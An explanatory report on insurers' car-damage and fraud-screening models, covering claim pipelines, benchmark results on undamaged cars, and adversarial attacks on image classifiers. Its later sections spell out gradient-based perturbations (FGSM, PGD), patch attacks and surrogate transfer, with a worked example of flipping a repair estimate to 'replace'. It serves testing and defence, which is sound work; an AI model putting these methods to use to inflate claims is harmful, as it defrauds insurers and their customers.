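# How insurance damage-assessment and document-fraud models are deceived, tested and made costly by failure

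## How insurers use models to assess damage and screen claims

Many motor insurers let a customer report a small accident by uploading photographs and a short description. Software then does part of the work that a claims handler and a vehicle assessor used to do between them. A damage-assessment model finds and classifies the damage in the photographs, often as the basis of a repair estimate. A fraud classifier scores the claim, or a document in it, for the likelihood of fraud. (A classifier is any model that sorts its inputs into categories: "dent" or "scratch", "suspect" or "not suspect".)

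Insurers have used AI to assess vehicle damage for several years. According to CollisionWeek's *Ageas UK Using Tractable AI on Auto Claims* (2020), Ageas was the first UK insurer to have AI produce complete damage assessments and estimates. Tractable's software identified the affected parts and the extent of the damage, then wrote a full estimate. Aviva (2022) used the software more narrowly, to help its engineers with remote estimates. In the United States, a large supplier is the Chicago company CCC Intelligent Solutions. According to its *4Q25 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), 27 of the top 30 US auto insurers are on its network, though this does not mean they have automated their claims. CCC Intelligent Solutions (2026) reported in February that more than 125 insurers had adopted its AI products, but that each product still handled only a low single-digit to low double-digit percentage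 of claims.

### One claim from upload to payment

Suppose a driver reverses into a concrete post and dents her rear bumper. She uploads four photographs, two sentences about what happened and a garage's quote for $1,100. The steps that follow are typical, though an insurer may skip some or run them in a different order.

The software first has to establish that the photographs are usable and show the insured car. CCC Intelligent Solutions' *Insurance Claims Management* describes the company's quality check for pictures that customers took outside a guided app. *RealityBench* (2026), a simulated test in which a model has to document a damaged car arriving at a repair shop, illustrates what a complete set of pictures includes. The record needs the whole car from about two car lengths away, the damage from about an arm's length with part of the next panel in view, a legible number plate, and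 the car together with a board that carries its vehicle identification number (VIN). A close-up of a dented bumper could come from any car of the same colour, so the pictures that identify the car matter as much as the one that shows the dent, although somebody could write the wrong VIN on the board.

Next, the damage-assessment model locates the parts and the damage. It is often a segmentation model, which labels each pixel in the photo, marking one region as bumper and a patch within it as dent. CCC's product for opening a claim predicts the main point of impact and whether the car is repairable or a total loss, then routes the claim by the insurer's rules. The car with the dented bumper is clearly repairable, so its claim moves on to the choice between repairing the bumper and replacing it.

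That choice has a large effect on the price, and a person still makes it in Mobile Jumpstart, the system that CCC has described most fully. The estimator photographs the car, the model detects damage and proposes an operation for each part, and the estimator reviews and finalises the repair-or-replace decisions (CCC Intelligent Solutions, 2025). The software then adds the operations that follow from those decisions, such as blending new paint into the old. CCC Intelligent Solutions (2026) reports that the tool captures on average 84% of the final repair bill in 70 seconds. Both accounts concern use by repairers, who have the car in front of them, unlike an insurer working from a customer's four photographs.

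CCC sells insurers a product called Estimate-STP (straight-through processing). Celent's *CCC*, a research firm's profile of the company, describes estimates with separate lines for parts, labour hours and taxes, and notes that each insurer decides which claims are eligible. When Indiana Farmers Insurance adopted the product, Autobody News' *Indiana Farmers Insurance Now Using AI-Powered Estimating from CCC* reported that it wrote estimates from photos with no human intervention, and that the 15 insurers that had it represented half of US auto claims volume. That figure is the insurers' share of the market, and given the usage CCC reported in 2026, far fewer claims can have gone through the product.

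Insurers usually set the price by combining the image model's output with other calculations. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes how, for storm damage to buildings, a vision model assesses the damage and the insurer's cost and coverage calculations turn that assessment into a payment. Car repairs are priced the same way, so if the model reports a cracked bumper where there is only a dent, the price tables will add a new bumper, the paint and the hours to fit it.

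Meanwhile, other software reads the driver's two sentences and the garage's quote. There is less public evidence for this step. AdjusterPro's *See the ways insurance adjusters are using AI* relays that Sentry Insurance uses Anthropic's language model Claude to summarise claim files from notes and diary entries. *CCC Launches AI-Powered Mobile Invoice Scanning for 20,000 Repair Shops* describes a phone tool for repairers that extracts the lines of a parts invoice and matches them to a repair order.

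The fraud classifier then scores the file. Verisk, an insurance data company, compares each claim with more than 1.9 billion others and, according to its *Claim Scoring*, gives investigators a likely fraud scenario with the score. CCC's newest product also screens for photos that are AI-generated, edited, reused or recaptured (taken of a screen or print), and for unrepaired old damage, according to Claims Journal's *CCC's Fraud Detection Tool Launch Comes With Side of Fraud Data* (2026). CCC Intelligent Solutions' *Cross-Carrier Fraud Search* describes a companion tool that searches up to ten years of other insurers' claims by VIN, phone number or number plate.

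The insurer picks a threshold and refers or refuses claims that score above it. If the bumper claim scores 35 out of 100, it passes with a threshold of 70 but goes to an investigator with a threshold of 30. InsuranceNewsNet's *GEICO Extends Relationship With CCC to Include Smart Digital Fraud Detection* covered an older arrangement between the insurer GEICO and CCC, in which the score itself also shifted with parameters that insurers set. Two insurers with the same supplier can therefore be exposed to quite different frauds.

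If the score is below the threshold and the claim is of an eligible kind, the insurer can make a straight-through payment, meaning it pays without human review. Otherwise the claim becomes a referral and goes to a handler or investigator. CCC Intelligent Solutions' *Insurance Fraud Detection Solutions* describes automatic escalation of suspicious claims before payment. Five Sigma, a claims software company, announced a system in December 2026 that Claims Journal reported moves a claim forward without a person as long as it stays within the insurer's rules. CCC's estimating products, by contrast, produce only the estimate, and a handler may still review an automated estimate before the insurer pays.

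For 2025 and 2026, the best-documented steps are damage detection, draft estimates and photo screening, and the documents come mostly from companies that sell these tools. Except for Sentry, the insurers named appear mainly in older announcements. It is unclear from these documents how many motor claims any of these insurers now pays on photographs alone.

### Where vision-language models have come in

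Each image model in this pipeline has traditionally been trained on labelled pictures to do one job. A vision-language model takes pictures and text together and answers in text, so an insurer can give it a new job by rewriting the instructions.

Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, compared a conventional image network with OpenAI's GPT-4o on photographs of damaged cars, each with one of six labels such as dent, scratch or broken lamp. The network got 83.7% of the test pictures right. GPT-4o got 82.3% with no special training, and 88.0% after training on the same kind of pictures. The gap between the network and the trained GPT-4o is about 13 of the 300 test pictures, and the paper sensibly calls the two comparable. GPT-4o could also report where the damage was, for instance that the broken glass was the windscreen, but the dataset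 had no location labels against which to score such answers.

Hogale, Pai and Ravi (2026), in *Grounding Agentic VLMs with Dedicated Segmentation for Fine-Grained Vehicle Damage Assessment*, found that a small version of the vision-language model Qwen-VL named the type of damage correctly 87.3% of the time but was less reliable at locating it. The model placed damage in reflections, missed long scratches and gave different answers for nearly identical crops of one picture. They therefore kept a segmentation model for finding the damage. Fixed rules then calculate the damaged area and a rough cost and look up the insurance cover, and the vision-language model writes the claim letter, damage report, coverage assessment and plan of action.

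To test whether this division of work helped, Hogale and colleagues had a larger model write 100 damage reports under each of three conditions and counted how many asserted damage the car did not have. The share was 92% when the model had only the claimant's written description, 78% when it had only the photograph, and 31% when the damage was marked on the photograph and summarised in text. A working system's rate would probably be higher than 31%, because human labellers made the marks in the test and a live claim would have only the segmentation model's attempt. But both Qwen models were small, and Hogale and colleagues allow that bigger ones may locate damage better.

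Research prototypes increasingly use vision-language models to name damage and write the text, but still use a single-purpose model to find the damage. It is harder to tell whether commercial damage models are changing in the same way. CCC uses the terms "photo AI" and "computer vision", which could describe either kind of model. The clearest named use of a general-purpose model by an insurer is Sentry's, which is for text.

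### Errors and attacks, in terms of the bumper claim

A false negative is a fraudulent claim or altered item that the system accepts as genuine. If the driver's dent is really two years old and the claim still scores 35, that is a false negative. A false positive is a genuine claim or item that the system flags: the dent is new, the driver is honest, and the claim scores 80 because her phone number resembles one in an old fraud file. (Researchers who work on damage detection use the same words for damage that a model misses or invents, which causes some confusion.)

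Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If 20 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent, the classifier might flag 14 of them with the threshold at 70, along with 49 of the 980 genuine claims. With the threshold at 50, it might flag 18 of the fraudulent claims and 147 of the genuine ones. The lower threshold catches four more frauds but puts 98 more honest customers under suspicion, and the share of referrals that are fraudulent falls from more than one in five to about one in nine. The better setting depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

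*Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* (2023) classifies attacks on models by when they happen. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that a trained model already in use gives the wrong output. The change may be an adversarial perturbation, a small alteration to an image's pixels that is calculated from how the model responds and is often invisible to a person. The photograph of the driver's dent could be altered so that she and any claims handler still see a dent, but the model outputs "cracked, replace".

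Poisoning happens earlier, in the data or labels from which the model learns. Someone might file a series of small staged claims that share some feature, so that if the insurer pays them, the fraud classifier learns in its next round of training to treat claims with that feature as genuine. Ordinary undetected fraud has a smaller, unintended effect of the same kind, because the insurer's records count fraudulent claims it paid without question as honest. This problem may be sizeable. Claims Journal reported that in a CCC-commissioned survey of 100 fraud investigation leaders at US auto insurers, 62% estimated that at least a tenth of suspicious claims are identified only after key decisions or payments.

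Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals (its structure and parameters) and can calculate directly which pixels to change. An employee of the supplier might have this access, but the driver does not. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, which here might be the estimate returned after each upload. An attacker can also build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the insurer's, and work out the perturbation on that. This can succeed because a perturbation made against one model often deceives others too. However, *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance* notes that rotating an image or changing its lighting may be enough to undo the effect.

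### Three failures that need different tests

The insurer might pay $2,400 on the bumper claim and later learn that it owed much less. This can happen in three different ways, and a test for one can miss the other two.

A damage model can be right about what a photo shows even when the photo is false evidence. A driver may photograph an old dent, or use an image generator to add a dent to an intact bumper, a misuse that Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn no longer takes professional skill. Either way, "dent, rear bumper" is the correct output, and a more accurate damage model would only price the false dent more precisely. Testing therefore has to cover the steps that check where a picture came from and what the car looked like before. A tester runs a mixed set of genuine, reused, edited and generated photos through those checks and counts both missed frauds and false alarms. The set should also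 include old dents, which appear to be a more common problem than generated images. When CCC analysed photos from more than 150,000 claims, its software flagged more than 20 claims for possible unrepaired prior damage for every one it flagged for possible AI generation, according to Claims Journal. These flags are not proven frauds, and a detector that misses good fakes would push the ratio up.

An evasion attack on the damage model adds a perturbation that nobody can see to a genuine photograph of new damage, so that the model misjudges the damage. In *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023) argue that slightly falsified car pictures could make an insurer open a reimbursement for much bigger damage than the real one. They base this on an analogy, not on a result for car claims. In the experiment they cite, by other researchers, a network labelled a picture "panda"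 with 57.7% confidence and labelled a copy that looked the same to people "gibbon" with 99.3%. Ordinary accuracy figures do not reveal this weakness because a normal test set contains no such pictures, and the model's confidence is no safeguard because it may rise when the model is wrong. Searching old claims for a matching photo will not help either, since the photo is new. A tester has to calculate perturbations against the model, with white-box access and again through a surrogate, and compare the damage estimate for each photo before and after.

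The remaining possibility is that a claimant takes advantage of the model's ordinary mistakes, with no forgery or calculation. If the model sometimes mistakes a reflection for damage, as Qwen-VL did, a claimant can photograph a wet car in low sun. If near-identical pictures produce different estimates, she can retake the photo until the estimate suits her, and may not think of it as fraud. Checks for edited or generated images should pass these photos, since they are unaltered. A tester therefore needs a large set of unaltered photographs, including undamaged cars and several shots of the same dent in different light, and needs to know how many attempts the upload page allows. Hatzesberger and Nonneman say that they did not systematically assess robustness across capture conditions, so their 88% gives little idea of how the model would perform when the claimant chooses those conditions.

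A fraudster might combine these in one claim by generating an image of a dent and then perturbing it so that the forgery screen passes it. The damage model then correctly assesses the dent in the fake image, while the fraud classifier misses the forgery. Testers should therefore record the output of every step, not just the final payment.

After an overpayment, inspecting the car helps identify the cause. If the bumper is intact and has had no recent repair, but the photo plainly shows a dent, the photo is false. If a person looking at the photo sees far less damage than the model reported, the model erred, and the insurer still has to determine whether somebody provoked the error. The best place to look for a calculated perturbation is the customer's original upload, which the insurer won't have if it keeps only a compressed copy.

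## A car-damage model tested on photos of undamaged cars

Perhaps the easiest way to exploit a damage-assessment model's ordinary mistakes is to submit a photo of an undamaged car and hope the model finds damage. Wang, Li and Wu (2022) tested several models against this kind of claim in *CarDD* (Car Damage Detection), which mainly presents a dataset that researchers still use to compare damage models.

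### The photographs and their labels

CarDD contains 4,000 photographs of damaged cars, on which annotators outlined more than 9,000 areas of damage. The photographs come from Flickr and the stock-photo agency Shutterstock, so they are sharp and varied but are not the pictures claimants send in. Wang and colleagues used statistics from Ping An, one of China's largest insurers, to choose six common types of damage: dents, scratches, cracks, shattered glass, broken lamps and flat tyres. Five Ping An experts worked on the labels with 15 other annotators. Each of the 15 had first scored over 90% recall on 100 pictures the experts had labelled.

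The labelling rules follow Ping An's claim standards, so they reflect how repairs are priced:

- Where types of damage overlap, a crack takes priority over a dent, and a dent over a scratch. A crack usually means welding or a new part, a dent means metalwork and paint, and a scratch means paint alone.
- Damage that runs across two parts counts as two areas, split along the edge between the parts, because Ping An charges for each damaged part separately.
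- Adjacent damage of the same type on one part counts as one area, because the charge is the same however much of it there is.

### What average precision measures

The usual score for a model of this kind is average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's marks that are correct, and recall is the share of the real damage that it finds. If TP is the number of correct marks, FP the number of false marks and FN the number of damaged areas the model missed, then:

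precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

A mark has to be in the right place to count as correct. This depends on how much the model's mask (the pixels it labels as damage) overlaps the annotator's outline. The overlap is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. If each covers 100 square centimetres and they share 70, the overlap is 70/130, or 0.54.

To calculate AP, a tester ranks the model's marks by confidence and works down the list. Suppose there are four dents in the test set and the model makes five marks, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 when the model finds the first dent and still 1 when it finds the second. When it finds the third, three of its four marks so far are right, so precision is 0.75. It never finds the fourth dent, which scores 0. The average over the four dents is 0.69, which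 papers usually write as 69. (The standard calculation also smooths the precision values, which makes no real difference here.)

Wang and colleagues did this with ten overlap requirements, from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and averaged the results. The mask with an overlap of 0.54 would count as correct under the loosest requirement and wrong under the other nine. A low AP can therefore mean missed damage, false marks or just inaccurate outlines.

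The best model, DCN+, had an overall mask AP of 57.0. It scored 90.0 for flat tyres, 89.6 for shattered glass and 70.8 for broken lamps, but only 40.5 for dents, 34.3 for scratches and 16.6 for cracks. The overall score was 77.7 under the loosest overlap requirement alone, so much of the shortfall came from imprecise outlines.

The three weak types are the ones a claimant is likely to report after a minor knock, and confusing them changes the repair. Scratches and cracks both tend to be thin lines of similar colour, and more than 90% of the cracks in CarDD are small (under 128 by 128 pixels in area). If a model classifies a scratch as a crack, the estimate may include a new part when the car only needed paint.

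### The test with undamaged cars

CarDD's ordinary test set has 374 photographs, all of damaged cars, so a score on it gives little idea of what a model does with an undamaged car. The accuracy figures from Hatzesberger and Nonneman have the same limitation, because their models had to choose one of six damage types and would have had to name one even for an undamaged car.

Wang and colleagues added 500 photographs of undamaged cars because a scammer might submit one to an insurer. Their examples include reflections on metal, body lines that resemble damage, cars covered in snow or dirt, and a distant shot of several cars.

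The team first ran the photographs through a classifier it had built earlier to find pictures of damaged cars for the dataset. The classifier discarded any photograph that it gave a probability above 0.9 of showing an undamaged car, which removed 449 of the 500. DCN+ then marked damage on 10 of the remaining 51, so the two steps together wrongly marked damage on 2% of the 500 undamaged cars. With a sample of this size, the true rate on similar photographs could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%.

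The false-alarm rate was 2% mainly because the filter removed 449 photos of undamaged cars before they reached DCN+. DCN+ marked damage on a fifth of the undamaged cars it did receive, though these were presumably the harder ones, and it might have done much better on the other 449. An insurer that runs a damage model without a filter shouldn't assume a 2% rate.

A filter can also reject honest claims. In an earlier check on 1,000 pictures, half of them damaged, this one classified 45 undamaged pictures as damaged and 12 damaged pictures as undamaged. Requiring a probability above 0.9 should reduce the second kind of mistake, but Wang and colleagues do not report how many of the 374 damaged cars the filter discarded, or whether the 500 undamaged photographs were separate from its training photographs. If some were the same, the figure of 449 overstates how well the filter works on new photographs.

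With the 51 leftover photographs in the test set, DCN+'s overall mask AP fell only from 57.0 to 55.8, but its AP for small damage fell from 34.6 to 23.8. A few false marks can cause a drop like this if the model is confident about them. In the example with four dents, one extra false mark would reduce AP from 69 to 44 if it had the highest confidence. If it had the lowest, AP would not change, although an insurer might still pay for the false damage. The count of 10 in 500 is therefore a better guide to false alarms than the change in AP, but it depends on the confidence threshold for counting a mark, which Wang and colleagues do not report.

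Only DCN+ had the large fall in small-damage AP. DCN, the plain version of the model, fell from 19.7 to 19.3. DCN+ owes most of its advantage on small damage to a training method that gives extra weight to hard examples, and a model that is more sensitive to faint scratches may also falsely detect more of them in clean paint. Its lead over DCN on small damage shrank from 15 points on damaged cars alone to less than five when the undamaged cars were included. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because it comes from marks on ten photographs, but an insurer that compares models only on damaged cars could easily overrate the more sensitive one.

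The test is limited evidence about fraud, partly because nobody chose or altered the photographs to deceive DCN+. A claimant can take many pictures and submit the one that works. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance, ten attempts would give about an 18% chance of at least one success, and someone who knew which reflections the model mistakes for damage should do better. The test also did not cover calculated pixel changes or generated damage. However, a working claims system may compare the photograph with the description and with other pictures of the car, which could stop some of these attempts. The success rate against a real insurer could therefore be higher or lower than 2%.

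Wang and colleagues also did not calculate a repair cost, so the false marks might have led to a little paint or to several new panels. They did not separately count false marks on the undamaged panels of damaged cars either. Those marks probably matter more to an insurer, because a claimant with one real scratch is much more believable than a claimant with none.

### When a mask crosses from one door to the next

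Because each part is charged separately, the position of an error can matter more than its size. Suppose, using invented figures, that a 60 cm scratch runs along a front door and ends at the door's rear edge, and that repainting each door costs £400. The model's mask covers the whole scratch but continues for another 5 cm, across the gap and onto the rear door. If the pricing software charges for every part the mask touches, the estimate includes both doors and the insurer pays £800.

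This mistake would barely lower AP. If the mask is as wide as the scratch, the overlap is 60/65, or 0.92, which counts as correct under nine of the ten requirements. A mask that covered only 40 cm of the scratch would produce the right price, but its overlap would be 0.67, which counts as correct under only four. A model that doubles the bill could therefore have a better AP than one that gets the price right.

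Some evidence suggests that models are prone to errors near the edges of car parts. In *ALBERT*, Panboonyuen (2025) describes a model that outlines damage and 61 car parts, developed with support from Thaivivat Insurance. He warns that it may perform worse where damage lies near a part boundary. The false positives of Hogale and colleagues' segmentation model were concentrated at the edges of damage, where a mask would spill onto the next panel. But neither paper measures how often such an error adds a part to the repair bill.

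An insurer could set its software to ignore a part when the mask covers only a sliver of it. That would fix the £800 estimate, but it would leave a customer with a real small scratch on the rear door unpaid. To choose a sensible cut-off, a tester needs photographs of damage close to the edges of parts, and should compare the parts the system charges for with those a human assessor would charge for.

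### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Scores on CarDD have improved since 2022, but unevenly. The model in *C-DiffDet+* (2025) uses information from the whole scene to interpret each patch of the picture. It marks damage with boxes instead of masks, so the fair comparison is with DCN+'s box scores.

| AP on CarDD | Wang and colleagues, DCN+ masks | Wang and colleagues, DCN+ boxes | *C-DiffDet+*, boxes |
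|---|---|---|---|
| All damage | 57.0 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
| Shattered glass | 89.6 | 90.1 | 94.2 |
| Flat tyre | 90.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| Broken lamp | 70.8 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Dent | 40.5 | 42.2 | 37.0 |
| Scratch | 34.3 | 42.3 | 42.6 |
| Crack | 16.6 | 29.6 | 42.2 |

Results improved most for cracks, though the test set has only 70 of them. Results for scratches barely changed, and those for dents got worse. The paper also reports a gain on small damage, but it defines "small" as under 32 by 32 pixels, so its figure may not be comparable with the 2022 one.

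Mask scores have improved less than box scores. In *CrashSplat*, Chileban, Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan (2025) trained YOLO11, a widely used detection model, on CarDD and reached a mask AP of 58.6. That is 1.6 points above DCN+, but the score appears to come from CarDD's validation pictures rather than its test set, so it is hard to tell whether this is real progress.

Both newer models do much worse on VehiDE, a dataset of 13,945 pictures designed for car insurance. *C-DiffDet+* reports a box AP of 33.9 overall and 15.1 for dents, while Chileban and colleagues got a mask AP of 30.2. They write that their model often misses part of the damage or marks shadows and reflections as damage. Wang and colleagues had already seen in 2022 that reflections caused false marks.

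Some of the apparent error comes from the labels. *C-DiffDet+* shows CarDD pictures in which the annotators' boxes are incomplete or loose, so a model can lose points for drawing more accurate ones. Ejaz, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Car Damage Detection using CNN and Object Detection Model*, attribute their detector's AP of 50 partly to it grouping damage that annotators had labelled separately. This may be harmless when the damage is all on one door, but not when it is spread across two.

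Ejaz and colleagues also put a filter for undamaged cars in front of their detector. The filter classified 98% of about 640 test pictures correctly. However, they tested the two steps together only for speed, so they have no figure comparable to the 10 in 500.

Two newer datasets contain many more undamaged examples. *Geo-vision* (Faghihi, Saki and Kogbeti-Wongo, 2026) uses 55,303 cropped pictures of car parts, some from Progi, a company that works in motor insurance. About 80% of the crops show no damage, which makes this a better test of false alarms than CarDD. The model only had to score each part for damage, and it reached an AP of 75.8, where a random ranking would get about 20. But the parts were already isolated, a step that a claims system has to do itself, and the score cannot be compared with AP for masks or boxes. *CAD 100K* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers over 100,000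 images, a fifth of them normal, but it is designed for car manufacturing and about 47% of it is synthetic.

Panboonyuen reports the highest recent figure, 94.7% accuracy across 25 damage types, for the model that Thaivivat supported. Its precision is 88.7% and its recall is 89.9%. These are not AP scores, and they come from a proprietary dataset, so they do not show that the model would beat the others on CarDD. The training data includes seven kinds of "fake damage", with labels such as mud and water drips. Teaching a model to recognise harmless marks seems a sensible way to reduce false alarms on undamaged cars, but Panboonyuen's main results include no separate score for it.

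Neither *C-DiffDet+* nor Chileban and colleagues repeated the test with 500 undamaged cars. Their models may mark damage on fewer than ten of them. The number could also be higher if the added sensitivity to cracks and faint scratches has the same side effect it seems to have had in DCN+.

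## Medical and vehicle images altered by small pixel changes

DCN+ marked damage on ten undamaged cars although nobody had tried to deceive it. Someone who can run the model, or a similar one, can calculate which pixels to change to cause an error instead of relying on a chance reflection. Researchers have mostly tried this on medical images and road signs. How far their results apply to car claims depends on how well an attacker can imitate the insurer's model and on what the upload page does to a photo before the model receives it.

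### Calculating the change

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the picture so that the loss goes up. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that would make the answer worse. The one-step attack, called the fast gradient sign method, moves every pixel by the same small amount in that direction:

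x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label, J is the loss and ε is the size of the change. The sign function reduces each pixel's gradient to +1 or −1. To get a particular wrong answer t, the attacker lowers the loss for t instead:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

A linear model shows how such small changes add up. Suppose a photo has 10,000 pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each pixel by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, sums the results and adds a constant. A score above 0 means "replace the bumper" and a score below 0 means "repair it". The photo scores −0.5. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 to the score, so all 10,000 add 1.0. The score rises to 0.5 and the insurer pays for a new bumper. Few people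 would notice the changes to the photo, since 0.01 is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file.

If the attacker had chosen each direction at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out and the score would typically have moved by only about 0.01. Testing a model with random noise therefore shows little about how it responds to an attack.

Real image models are not linear, so the gradient is a reliable guide only close to the current picture. The repeated attack takes smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one:

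x₀ = x

xₙ₊₁ = Clip( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₙ, y)) )

The Clip function keeps every pixel within ε of its original value, however many steps the attacker takes. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD), and it usually starts from a slightly randomised copy of the picture.

### The altered mammogram

In an example from Luciano and colleagues, a small change to an X-ray made a model classify a benign tumour as malignant, which would have entitled the patient to a much bigger refund. The companion paper, *Adversarial Artificial Intelligence in Insurance*, describes the experiment. It used a public collection of mammograms, including 64 with benign abnormalities and 52 with malignant ones. The team rotated these images to get more training examples and trained a convolutional network, a common type of image model, to tell the two apart. They then attacked the network using PGD, with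 full access to its internals.

The network classified 95.9% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 87.8% when each pixel could change by at most 0.002, to 69.1% at 0.005, and to 51.2% at 0.010, which is about what guessing would achieve. If the mammograms' pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.010 is the same size as the one in the linear example. According to the paper, bigger changes deceive the model more often but are also easier for a trained eye to see.

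All the reported accuracies correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 123, which is more than the 116 abnormal mammograms in the collection, so the test images probably included rotated copies. If other copies of the same mammograms were in the training set, 95.9% overstates how good the network was. The paper also does not count the two kinds of error separately. An insurer overpays when the model classifies a benign tumour as malignant, but the opposite error would reduce the claim.

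Neither paper calculates a payment. The insurer would pay the bigger refund only if it relied on the model's diagnosis without other evidence, and according to the companion paper, checks are likely to work better when more of the patient's medical data accompanies the image. The experiment is good evidence that a small alteration can change a diagnosis, but the insurer's loss is hypothetical.

### Billing incentives in medicine

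Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues explored attacking medical images for insurance money in 2018, in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They built three classifiers, modelled on leading medical systems, to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. They attacked the classifiers with PGD and with patches, which are small calculated images pasted visibly onto the picture. For comparison, they also pasted in pieces of real images that the model had classified most confidently as the wrong answer.

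| Accuracy | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, calculated on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, calculated on a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Patch, calculated on the model itself | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, calculated on a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Pasted piece of a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

PGD reduced accuracy to zero here with a maximum change of 0.02, while the mammogram network kept 39% accuracy at apparently the same limit. The teams may have scaled their pixels differently or used different numbers of steps. A tester who runs only one version of an attack could easily overestimate a model's robustness.

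The surrogates in this experiment had the same architecture as the models under attack, which helped the attacker. Finlayson and colleagues considered this realistic because most successful medical classifiers were adapted from a few public networks.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning*, give more weight to financial incentives. American doctors and hospitals earn more when an insurer accepts a more expensive billing code, and insurers earn more when they refuse it. Many providers already choose codes with the insurer's software in mind. In the article's mildest example, the Endocrine Society, a professional body, advised against billing for "metabolic syndrome" in obese patients because insurers are likely to refuse that combination. It recommended billing instead for the component conditions, such as high blood pressure, so every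 code on the claim would still be true. Axios' *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) reports Finlayson's view that existing billing games could be considered "proto-adversarial attacks". In his *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), he explains that the group widened its argument beyond diagnosis because most machine learning in the health industry was in insurers' claims processing.

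In their 2019 article, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues also predict how fraud would develop. Suppose an insurer pays to remove a mole only if a melanoma classifier has confirmed that it looks dangerous. A dishonest clinic would start by submitting photos of other patients' moles. If the insurer then checked that each photo came from the right patient, the clinic would move on to altering the pixels of genuine photos. It could choose borderline moles, on which doctors already disagree, so that a human reviewer would have little reason to object. The researchers wrote that such attacks had yet to be found in health care. They argue from motive, technical feasibility and the gaming that already happens.

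### The 2017 dispute over object detectors

At about the same time, researchers were disputing whether these attacks mattered outside the laboratory. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, argued that they mostly didn't matter for self-driving cars. They altered photos of stop signs to make an early version of YOLO miss the signs, then printed the results and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO detected the sign in 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered with the repeated attack. From a metre and a half, the rates were 28% and 27%, so the alteration no longer made much difference, though YOLO was poor at that distance even with unaltered signs. A moving car photographs a sign many times from many distances, so a majority vote over the frames should correct the occasional miss.

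Three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, qualified this view within months in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). They made another detector, Faster R-CNN, miss a sign by slightly changing a single image, but called this result "of no practical significance". They wanted a pattern that worked from every viewpoint, and the ones they found were large and obvious.

An insurance claim is much closer to the case the sceptics dismissed, because the insurer receives a few still photos and whoever uploads them controls every pixel. The 2018 medical paper made a similar reply about clinics, which take images in standard positions with standard exposure, so a perturbation does not have to survive changes of angle and light.

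However, uploading the photo may disrupt the attack. When Lu, Sibai and Fabry halved the resolution of ten individually altered images and then restored it, Faster R-CNN went from finding none of the signs to finding all ten. In the linear example, if the software shrinks the photo by averaging each block of four pixels, and the attacker had raised two pixels in each block and lowered the other two, the changes cancel and the score returns to −0.5. If the attacker had changed all four in the same direction, the average would keep the full change. Resizing therefore tends to remove fine patterns but not coarse ones. It did little against the large patterns that Lu, Sibai and Fabry had designed to work from many viewpoints. For one sign, detections rose only from 1 in 110 to 8 in 110.

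Later work has produced physical objects that deceive detectors more reliably, but these are not small pixel changes. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a 3D object designed by computer to deceive two driving detectors at once. It succeeded 54% to 66% of the time after the researchers replaced one of the detectors with a model the object had not been designed to deceive. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) misled traffic-sign classifiers, both on screen and outdoors, with changes disguised as cracks, rust and dirt on the signs. On a car, marks like these would look like damage, so a claimant who added them would be faking damage in the ordinary way.

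### Attacks through a surrogate model

A claimant would usually have to work through a surrogate, and whether the perturbation transfers depends largely on how similar the two models are.

Among conventional detectors, whether an attack transfers depends heavily on the model family. According to *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), perturbations transferred between models that shared a backbone, the part of a network that extracts visual features, even if one model drew boxes and the other labelled pixels. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against pedestrian detectors. A patch made for one version of YOLO succeeded 87% of the time against another version, but patches made for YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN. In 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry found that the small changes they made to deceive Faster R-CNN did not deceive YOLO.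 Patches also become less effective when transferred between tasks. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches not optimised for detectors lowered the average precision of YOLO-v11 only from 45.7 to 41.5. Combining the patches with ordinary image noise lowered it to 25.5, though some of that drop presumably came from the noise itself.

This suggests that a damage-assessment model with an unusual backbone is harder to attack from outside. Chileban and colleagues' damage model, by contrast, is a version of YOLO11, which anyone can download.

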